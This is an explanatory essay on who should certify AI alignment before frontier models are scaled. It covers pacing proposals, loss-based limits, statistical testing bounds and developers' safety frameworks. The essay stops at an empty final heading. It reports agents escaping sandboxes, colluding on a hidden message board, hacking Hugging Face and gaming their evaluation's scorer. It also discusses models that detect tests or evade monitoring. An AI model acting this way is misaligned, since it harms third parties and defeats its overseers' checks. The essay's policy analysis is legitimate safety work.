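# Who certifies that AI alignment is adequate before frontier scaling proceeds

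## The decision a certifier of AI scaling has to make

Certification of AI scaling is a proposed form of oversight in which a frontier developer may build or use a more capable AI model only after a certifier confirms that the developer's existing systems are safe enough to build on. Frontier developers are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The certifier could be, for example, the developer itself, an outside evaluator, a government regulator or an international body.

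Scaling means moving to a more capable model. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then reward it for good answers and good conduct until it can solve problems and work as an assistant. They can get a better model by using more computing power or better algorithms, and AI systems now do a growing part of the research, so a developer can scale without a bigger data centre.

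Alignment is the degree to which an AI system reliably does what its developers and users legitimately intend. A highly capable model can still be poorly aligned. For example, it may be very good at breaking into computers and often break into ones its developer has put off limits.

Certification responds to the worry that AI capabilities will improve faster than the methods for checking and controlling them. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined figures that OpenAI had published on 13 of its models and found that the models' error in predicting text had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The figures cover one company's models on one body of text (the company's own code), and better prediction does not necessarily make a model more dangerous. Still, they suggest that whoever checks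 these systems has less time between one model and the next. Current models also help build their successors, so a fault in one may carry over to the next. These concerns motivate the idea of a gate, a point at which development or release must stop until someone judges that a stated condition holds.

### Amodei's plan and the incident behind it

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran them as agents, which take many actions in a row without a person directing each one, in sandboxes, environments closed off from the internet. It had switched off certain safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI's technical report describes how the agents exploited an unknown flaw in a shared software store, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from two research organisations,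 METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had been using an unsanctioned message board (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 worked on the attack, according to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. The agents were trying to get a better result on the test, and they spent days trying to trick the program that scored it.

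Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) called for developers to improve their models more slowly. He granted that the attack had hurt nobody and cost little, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm just as misaligned and more capable might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. AI had also been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and this too had changed his mind. He had seen little sense in the pause that others proposed in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach anyone much about alignment. He argued that an extra year or two would now give researchers something to study.

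Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each developer gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, close to what an employee has. Developers in democratic countries then coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei said companies would take "adequate time to align and safeguard their models" and third-party evaluators would confirm it, but he denied that this meant a halt to training.

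The certifier's decision depends almost entirely on what "adequate" and "confirm" mean. Amodei asks the evaluators to verify that a company keeps its commitments, to report incidents and to help assess alignment. A company could agree to all of that and still start its next training run when the evaluators remain unconvinced. The step on common standards has companies and governments working together but doesn't settle which of them makes the final decision, and the global step raises the same difficulty among states. Within days of the essay, Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and pointed out that Amodei's own company was then winning the race he wanted to slow.

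Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) gives an early outline, in five principles, of a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. The requirements in the table follow Constantin's *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) and Parekh's *AI* (2026). The right-hand column lists questions that the drafters of such a law would have to answer.

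| Principle | What the law would require | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The company assesses risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using it internally | Must anyone outside the company agree with the assessment? |
| Testing and auditing | Government or licensed private testers examine models, and can block releases and internal training | Which of the two, and who licenses the private ones? |
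| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders work inside the company, much as bank supervisors do | Do their doubts bind the company? |
| Speed limit | The company waits before a significantly more capable model can help to improve the next one | Who rules that a model is "significantly" more capable? |
| Pacing the frontier | Capability thresholds block models that lack matching gains in safety and security | Who judges that the gains match? |

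This goes further than the September plan because the second principle gives testers the power to block. Amodei has at least a candidate for the last row. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports his suggestion that Congress could empower a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to determine when a pause is warranted. He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states may add to, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If states added their own requirements, a developer might answer to several certifiers at once.

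Anthropic put off pretraining its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest, to protect them better against theft and to improve their alignment. Amodei said the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January." Under this arrangement, Anthropic sets the test, gathers and marks the results, and decides whether to go on.

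### Five functions in one decision

Those jobs need not sit with one body. An early white paper, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues' *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), divided the regulation of frontier models into setting standards, giving regulators a view of development, and ensuring compliance. For a scaling decision that division is too coarse, since the people who judge the evidence may have no power to act on their judgement. Five functions are worth keeping apart:

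- setting the adequacy standard, the test that the developer's systems have to pass;
- producing the evidence, which means running evaluations, collecting records from monitoring and writing up the argument that the systems are safe;
- judging whether the evidence meets the standard;
- exercising stop power, the practical or legal ability to prevent a training run, an internal use or a release;
- reviewing the decision, on appeal or after new facts come to light.

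Suppose a developer called Calder wants its current model, C4, to write much of the code for training a successor, C5. A standards institute allows this only if Calder's monitoring software catches at least 95% of sabotage attempts. Calder's staff plant 400 acts of sabotage in C4's work, and the software catches 388, or 97%. An evaluator stationed inside the company distrusts the staff's examples and plants 200 of her own. The software catches 182 of these, or 91%.

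If Calder is the judge, training goes ahead, and its managers can sincerely believe that the larger test counts for more. Calder fails if the evaluator is the judge, but if only Calder's board can stop the run, the board can ignore her 91% result. A regulator with full power to stop the run is no more effective if it depends on Calder for evidence and receives only the first test. The institute may also have chosen 95% because Calder had told it that 99% was out of reach, in which case Calder influenced the standard before anyone ran a test.

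Six weeks into training, an engineer finds that C4 could tell the staff's planted sabotage from real sabotage, so the 97% means very little. Someone now has to be able to reopen the decision. If nobody outside Calder has that authority, the approval stands until Calder chooses to withdraw it.

Some proposals already divide the work this way. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026, on the forum LessWrong) describes a scheme in which a legislature sets a waiting period, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. The developer files a short digital fingerprint of the exact model version with an auditor, then tests that version until the period ends. In an emergency, the auditor may release one named version early to deal with a specific incident, and a standards body or the legislature then confirms or revokes the exception. The condition for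 ordinary use is a number of days, which is easy to verify, but a model can meet it without anyone outside the developer having concluded that the model is aligned.

### Before training, before internal deployment, before release

At a gate before training, the certifier has the least evidence, because the model does not exist yet. The certifier has to reason from the model's predecessor, the developer's security and monitoring, and forecasts of the new model's capabilities. Anderljung and colleagues listed risk assessments before training among the stricter practices that frontier models would probably come to warrant, and called such practices nascent. Anthropic's postponement of pretraining is a self-imposed gate of this kind. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based on pretraining loss (the error in predicting text). Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model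 capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers would not cross these limits until their monitoring had reached a given milestone.

The next position is before internal deployment, the developer's own use of a model inside the company, including for AI research. By then there is a finished or nearly finished model to test. Anthropic has begun an experiment in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) puts these waits into an existing model of how AI development might accelerate. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by about four months, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. The effect is small because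 research continues during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The exact numbers depend on the forecasting model, but this reason is harder to dispute, and it implies that a short wait is useful mainly for what someone finds out during it.

The familiar point at which to require certification is before a model's release. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that laws in California and New York already require frontier developers to test their models and publish a summary of the results, though a duty to publish is much weaker than a duty to wait for approval. One practical advantage of certifying at release is that the model is complete, so the certifier can test it together with the safeguards that will be in place for public use.

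Certification at release also comes too late for anything that goes wrong inside the company. The main actor in the Hugging Face attack was what OpenAI calls an internal-only research model, so a certifier who reviewed models only before release would have had no occasion to examine it. OpenAI's technical report adds that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. An internal model can also be stolen, or pass on its faults by helping to train a successor, months before anyone applies to release it. Some models that a developer uses every day may never be released.

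However, the incident supports a gate before internal deployment less than it seems to. The agents broke out during an evaluation, and Annawang's rule exempts safety testing, as any such rule must, because the certifier's evidence comes from testing. To prevent the attack, a certifier would have needed some control over how OpenAI ran its tests, or knowledge of what had already gone wrong in them. Agents had begun communicating through the shared software store in May and had caused an outage there in early July. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

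### What to ask of a certifier

A certifier first needs the expertise to tell good evidence from bad. Beyond the simple comparison of 97% with 95%, it has to ask whether C4 could spot the planted sabotage, which takes knowledge of how these models behave. The developers have much of that knowledge.

A certifier's independence depends on what it stands to gain or lose by its decision. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer that judges itself faces such a delay each time it decides against scaling. An outside evaluator does not bear the delay directly, but may depend on the developer for fees or continued access.

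Speed matters because a certifier can err not only by approving an unsafe system but also by delaying a safe one and whatever good it would have done. When new models arrive every few months, a six-month review may not finish until the developer has already replaced the system.

Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it regulates, resembles a lack of independence but develops over time. An agency may begin with no stake in the outcome and gradually acquire one as it recruits from the companies, relies on them for information and sends staff to work for them.

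Accountability concerns who answers for a wrong decision, and whether they answer to shareholders, a court, a legislature or voters. Amodei holds that complying with an AI law should not shield a company from liability for harm it causes through lack of reasonable care. On that view, a developer with a certifier's approval could still lose in court. Whether the certifier should also be held accountable for its approval is a separate question, and the answer affects how willing it will be to approve.

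## What "adequate" alignment means and how vague standards give the judge discretion

Amodei's phrase "adequate time to align and safeguard their models" doesn't specify a length of time or a test. Legal scholars call such a requirement a standard rather than a rule. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule in advance, for example by setting a speed limit of 100 km/h. If they instead adopt a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, a judge decides what counts as reasonable after the driver has driven.

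Rules and standards both have drawbacks. To write a good rule, lawmakers have to work out the right answer for many situations ahead of time, and they will get some wrong. A speed limit, for example, can be too high in fog and too low on an empty road at noon. Under a standard, every driver has to guess what a court will think, and every court has to work out the answer again. Kaplow reasoned that rules therefore suit conduct that happens often and in much the same way, while standards suit conduct that is rare and varied. Frontier scaling is rare and varied, since a handful of companies do it a few times a year and each new model differs from the last in ways that nobody fully predicted. On these grounds alone, lawmakers would do well to choose a standard.

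But choosing a standard over a rule also shifts the power to decide cases from whoever writes it to whoever applies it. The writer of a rule settles most cases in advance, so the person applying it mainly has to measure. Requiring approval before scaling gives the certifier more discretion than a court has, because a driver can act on a guess about what "reasonable" means and argue about it later, whereas a developer has to wait for the certifier to decide what "adequate" means for its particular model. If the developer is its own certifier, it makes that decision itself.

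### The same words in nuclear, drug and AI law

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission applies a standard almost as vague as Amodei's. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, it may license a plant only if the plant will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public." Congress never defined the phrase, so the commission has interpreted it through long technical regulations and case-by-case judgement. It does not take adequate protection to mean zero risk. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission may not consider cost when deciding what is adequate, but may do so when requiring more than adequate protection.

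US drug law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works. That phrase sounds as vague as "adequate" alignment, but since 1962 Congress has defined it as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. For decades the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally read the plural "investigations" as requiring two trials, and in 1997 Congress let it accept one trial with confirming evidence. FDA officials still have a lot of discretion over whether a drug's benefits justify its harms. But a company knows before it starts what kind of study it has to run, and it cannot substitute a good argument for that study.

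The table compares these two laws with four current AI texts: California's frontier AI law, SB 53; the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI; the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework; and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the danger from the company's own models.

| Text | Wording of the test | Who decides whether a case meets it |
|---|---|---|
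| Atomic Energy Act | "adequate protection" | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| US drug law | "substantial evidence" | The FDA |
| California's SB 53 | "adequacy of mitigations" | The developer, which must publish how it goes about this |
| EU code of practice | risks are "acceptable" | The developer, by criteria it writes itself, under the supervision of the EU's AI Office |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | OpenAI |
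| Anthropic's *Risk Report* | risk is "low" | Anthropic, with comments from outside reviewers |

The AI wording is no vaguer than the nuclear wording, but the last column differs. In all four AI texts, the company that wants a model to pass is the first to judge whether it does.

Labels like these can also change without much new evidence. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's models "very low, but not fully negligible." In August 2026 Anthropic moved its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", while acknowledging that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low." If a law had required a rating of "very low" before scaling could proceed, the judge could have used the same evidence to approve or block it.

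Companies have reasons to want this latitude. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained that the latest version of Anthropic's scaling policy abandons its unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He has a point, because a company bound to a bad rule may have to do something foolish. But outsiders can rarely show that a company has broken a flexible commitment.

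### How many clean tests would be enough

One obvious way to make a vague standard precise is to set a number. Suppose a law prohibited any model that commits serious sabotage more than once in a million tasks. If a certifier runs *n* tests and sees no sabotage, what can it conclude?

If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance that all *n* come out clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians find the 95% upper bound by asking how large *p* could be before a clean run became a 5% fluke:

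(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

So at this level of confidence, 300 clean tests rule out failure rates above about 1%. To rule out rates above one in a million, the certifier needs about three million clean tests. If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the certifier needs about 4.7 million tests instead.

A frontier developer could run three million short conversations, but three million long tasks would be harder. If each task takes an agent eight hours, 10,000 agents working around the clock would need 100 days, longer than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require before a new model can help with research. A sabotage rate of one in a million is also not obviously safe, because a company whose agents complete ten million tasks a day would still have about ten acts of sabotage daily.

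In June 2026 OpenAI described a way to predict a model's behaviour before release by simulating its deployment. According to the forum post *the perilous state of frontier ai*, the exercise covered about 1.3 million conversations and its predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5, which is good for forecasting common faults. But the method could not predict faults rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and an event that happens once in a million messages is five times rarer than that.

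The 3/*n* bound also assumes that trials are independent and representative, and AI tests often break both assumptions. If evaluators write 300 scenarios and run 10,000 small variations of each, they get three million results but learn about something closer to 300 situations. Agents can also influence one another. The 1,200 agents in OpenAI's July evaluation shared a message board, so they were not 1,200 independent trials. And the situations evaluators think of may not resemble the ones that users, some of them malicious, will create.

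A worse problem is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Take a model that misbehaves only when it believes the situation is real, and suppose that it believes this in a fraction *q* of the tests. Failures then appear in testing at the rate *qp* instead of *p*. After *n* clean tests the certifier knows only that *qp* is below 3/*n*, so the bound on the real failure rate is

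*p* < 3/(*qn*)

If the model sees through 99% of the tests, *q* is 0.01 and the certifier needs 300 million clean tests to reach one in a million. If it sees through all of them, no number of tests is enough. The certifier does not know *q* and cannot learn it from clean results, because a safe model and a well-disguised unsafe one both produce them. Evaluators can try to raise *q* by building tests from records of real use, or look inside the model for signs that it suspects a test. How well this has worked is again a matter of judgement. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

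### Arguing that a model is safe

Since testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates, developers combine it with argument. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British offshore oil operators have had to write them since the 1990s because of the Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people. The writer starts with a main claim, such as "the risk is low", and divides it into smaller claims until a reader can check the basis for each one.

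Anthropic's August 2026 report takes this form. Its section on misalignment has eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do harm without getting caught) and that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has missed is "very unlikely." Anthropic gives four lines of support for the second claim and rates each separately. It considers such misalignment "unlikely" based on its experience with earlier models and its alignment tests, but only "somewhat unlikely" based on its experiments with deliberately bad training and its review of how it trained these models.

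Whether four modest assurances add up to a strong one depends on how much they overlap. Suppose a reader starts at even odds of hidden misalignment and takes "unlikely" to mean 20% and "somewhat unlikely" to mean 35%. (These figures are illustrative, not Anthropic's.) If the four lines of evidence are fully independent, the odds multiply, and the probability of hidden misalignment falls to about 2%. If all four share a blind spot, for instance because a model that can hide its faults would have passed every one of them, the reader has little more than the best single line and stays near 20%. "Very unlikely" fairly describes 2% but not 20%. A certifier has to judge which case is closer to the truth, because no test result will settle it.

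METR staff reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough, rather than that Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light. METR worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing and METR changed none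 of its conclusions.

A certifier reading that review would pass Anthropic if the law required the risk to be low, because the best available guess is that it is, but would fail Anthropic if the law required it to have shown that the risk is low. Two certifiers could agree about every fact in the review and still reach different verdicts, because a word like "adequate" doesn't specify who carries the burden of proof. Drug law puts that burden on the company, which can't get approval for a drug that probably works without a proper trial to show it.

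METR agreed because the models were too weak to do much harm, but that assurance does not extend to stronger models. On this evidence, a certifier could reasonably approve continued use of the July models and still refuse to let Anthropic build their successors.

METR had reached a similar split verdict in May, on an earlier Anthropic report. Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that the report's evidence did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no." On the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. It agreed because of other evidence, including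 its own evaluations and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. So the verdict can also depend on what evidence a certifier may consider. A certifier limited to the developer's report would probably have failed a model that it would have passed with outside evidence.

### Pachocki's numerical limit

Because so much rests on judgement, a bright line is appealing. The first ones in AI law used computing power. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that this suited regulators because more capable models took ever more chips and energy to train, which governments could track, and the amount roughly predicted what a model would be able to do. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations. But Kaplan writes that algorithms have improved so much that most of the Claude models released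 in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than that. So when the rule was barely a year old, some of the world's most capable models already seemed to fall outside a definition meant for them, which is the drawback of rules that Kaplow described.

Pachocki's proposal of November 2026 uses pretraining loss, which measures the result of pretraining instead of its inputs. A language model reads text as tokens, which are chunks of a few characters each, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is −ln of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 if that probability was 100%, 0.69 if it was 50%, and 2.3 if it was 10%. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is the average loss over text that the model never saw in training, and a lower figure means better prediction.

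Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on this measure and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.7, but admits that he does not know what they will be. In the fit by Cotra and Denain, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.8 to 0.7 would take about four and a half years at the older rate and about eight months at the recent one.

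Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". For each limit, developers would write down in advance a concrete milestone for how well they must understand and monitor AI behaviour before going further. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, the tools that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He expects today's ways of auditing alignment to get worse as models improve and evaluation awareness rises (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He has not proposed where the first limit should be or when it should start.

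Even the number needs some interpretation. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide the same text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. If a passage has a total loss of 1,200, a model that splits it into 1,300 tokens averages 0.92 per token, while one that splits it into 1,600 averages 0.75 without predicting the text any better. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to correct for, and they are right, since one can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead.

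Cheating is harder to rule out. A developer that wants to stay within a limit needs its model to look worse than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its measured perplexity is infinite. An auditor would catch that trick at once, but finding subtler ones would require reading the training code and data. Sometimes it would be unclear whether a change was cheating, for instance if a company had other reasons to train models to predict several tokens at a time.

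Kaplan, replying for Anthropic in December, had three objections to loss as the basis for a limit. The first is that it misses what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards good answers. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures he used, with scores on Anthropic's index of general capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
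| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so a limit on loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress over that period.

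Kaplan's second objection is that developers can shift the figure by changing how they set up training or format the test text, a concern similar to that of Larsen and colleagues. The third is that a cap on pretraining would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous stage. A model that learns from rewards can learn to cheat for them, and Anthropic researchers reported in November 2025 that models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks later deceived people and evaded monitoring in other settings. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites a further point from Kaplan's reply, that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train and then leap ahead once the limit lifted.

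The third objection is the most damaging, because the other two show only that the limit is incomplete or needs an auditor, and Pachocki himself wrote "and other measurements." Larsen and colleagues accept that pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They would still adopt the limit, because it would be a first working standard to build on. Kaplan would rather track a combination of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. That covers more of the danger but makes the limit much less clear-cut, because someone has to decide what to do when only one measure looks alarming.

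### Who decides that the milestone has been reached

The loss figure determines when developers have to stop, but the milestone determines when they may start again, and judging whether it has been met involves discretion. Suppose a laboratory builds a tool that reads a model's internal activity and catches 90% of planted sabotage. The judge would have to decide whether the tool counts as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, and whether it still counts if it has only been tested on models with no reason to hide from it. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) concerns a different kind of limit, on the computing power that companies spend to improve their models, but one of its requirements applies here: reasonable experts should largely agree on how a definition classifies a given case, even if they disagree about how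 much the case matters. An audited loss figure comes close to meeting that requirement, but the term "successor" does not meet it.

Pachocki wants something more concrete, and developers could get part of the way there by requiring a monitor to catch, say, 99% of the sabotage attempts in a secret collection written by outsiders. This rule would be clear, but the tests behind it would have all the weaknesses of the 3/*n* bound, especially if the model could recognise the planted cases. Replying to Davidmanheim, the commenter Zach Stein-Perlman objected that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, or is likely to find out soon. If he is right, whoever sets a milestone has to choose between one that is easy to check but proves little and one that would prove a lot but depends on somebody's judgement.

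Such a limit would still change what happens while experts disagree. Anthropic kept using its models while it and METR disagreed about how well the company had made its case. Under Pachocki's scheme, a developer would stay below the limit while the milestone was in dispute, so the side that wants to proceed would bear the burden of proof. Developers could weaken this by rewriting the limit once it began to constrain them. Anthropic's August report says the company had updated its own threshold for automated AI research since the previous report, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Larsen and colleagues support Pachocki's proposal on condition that "a reasonable third party" adjudicates it. He has not named one, and if the developers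 adjudicate it among themselves, the companies held at the limit will decide when it lifts.

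## Developers certifying themselves

Developers already certify most frontier models themselves. They work from published frameworks that name the capabilities they consider dangerous and the safeguards they will add when a model acquires them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 of these frameworks, of which nine set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. California now requires the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but each developer writes and applies its own and can revise it.

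### Who decides at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's main assessment is the Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), staff experts assess the risks and draft the report, other employees criticise it, and outside experts usually comment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the policy, then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what Anthropic may develop or release. After approving the report, they share it with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees that elects most of the board.

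The board and the Trust must approve the report along with the two executives if marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This is Anthropic's term for arguing that a model adds little danger because rivals' models pose much the same danger anyway. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the reports also let Anthropic signal that risk across the industry is unacceptably high even when it decides to proceed.

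In ordinary cases the Trust has weaker powers. In April it gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic now needs its approval for the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). The reviewers may publish their criticisms but cannot delay a model. The policy gives the board and the Trust no procedure for reversing the executives' decision, although a board can always replace a chief executive.

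Anthropic can also begin using some models internally without first publishing a Risk Report. If it determines that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and the policy does not require it to stop using the model in the meantime. A separate review takes place before internal deployment, but Anthropic conducts that itself too.

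Whether outside review is required can depend on how Anthropic's executives interpret a threshold. Review is compulsory if the Trust requests it, or if a Risk Report is heavily redacted and covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. One way to meet that threshold is for AI to double the pace of AI progress, with further acceleration likely. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The next day it told investors that the company had met it, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the expected direction of research. But the threshold rule on outside review applies to models, so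 someone at Anthropic still has to decide whether the second statement triggers it.

OpenAI more clearly separates the people who advise from those who decide. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* summarises the first version of the company's framework, which created a Preparedness team to evaluate risks and a Safety Advisory Group to advise on them. Under the 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. Peters reported in September 2024, in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*, that the committee has the authority to delay a launch. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it promised the attorney general of Delaware that the committee could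 halt a release.

Google DeepMind's framework sets "critical capability levels" at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Staff make the case that the safeguards are good enough, and internal governance bodies decide whether to accept it. The February 2025 edition gave three councils as examples of these bodies but did not make clear which would prevail in a disagreement, or whether Google's chief executive could overrule all of them.

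| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepares the evidence | Staff experts | Preparedness staff | Safety and model staff |
| Advises | Other staff and, usually, outside experts | Safety Advisory Group | Unclear |
| Decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the Trust if marginal risk plays a major role | OpenAI's leadership | Internal governance bodies |
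| Can delay or reverse | The board, through its general authority over executives | The board's Safety and Security Committee | Unclear |

Staff much lower in a developer's hierarchy can also stop some activities. In August 2026 OpenAI described a new monitoring system that pages its safety, security and research teams when a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For the larger decision to train or release a model, the frameworks do not make pausing the default when there is doubt.

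### How promises to stop have changed

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. The October 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but replaced tests specified in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from the danger level. It also extended the time between full evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic had finished its latest round three days late and thought that a short interval led to rushed tests. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Opus 4 was the first model to which Anthropic applied that standard.

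The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic replaced the policy in which it had promised to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. In the new policy, Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it firmly promises to delay in only two situations. The first is when it is about to have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, in which case it must match them. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

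This argument is serious, but it creates a problem when several companies adopt it. Suppose two equally capable developers each promise to delay until they match the other's safety measures, provided that the other's are strong. Both keep the promise if they are careful, but they also keep it if neither is careful, because the condition is never met.

OpenAI has similarly loosened its rules. At first it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk after safeguards. Its April 2025 revision allowed it to consider releasing one that posed a "critical" risk if a rival had already released something similar, as Fortune (2025) reported. In August 2026 the company began rewriting the framework again because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. Most of the document dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging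 Face* (2026).

Developers do not always revise their rules to avoid being constrained by them. Anthropic changed its definition of the AI-research threshold in April and again in July 2026, then announced in November that it had met the threshold, which suggests it was not trying to define the problem away. Some of the old rules were also poor ones, written before anyone knew what the models would be like. Still, in every one of these cases, the company that the rule would have constrained decided how to change it. In the same policy, Anthropic itself writes that the best approach is probably for third parties to govern all frontier developers and "determine which such arguments are adequate."

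### Models that developers have delayed

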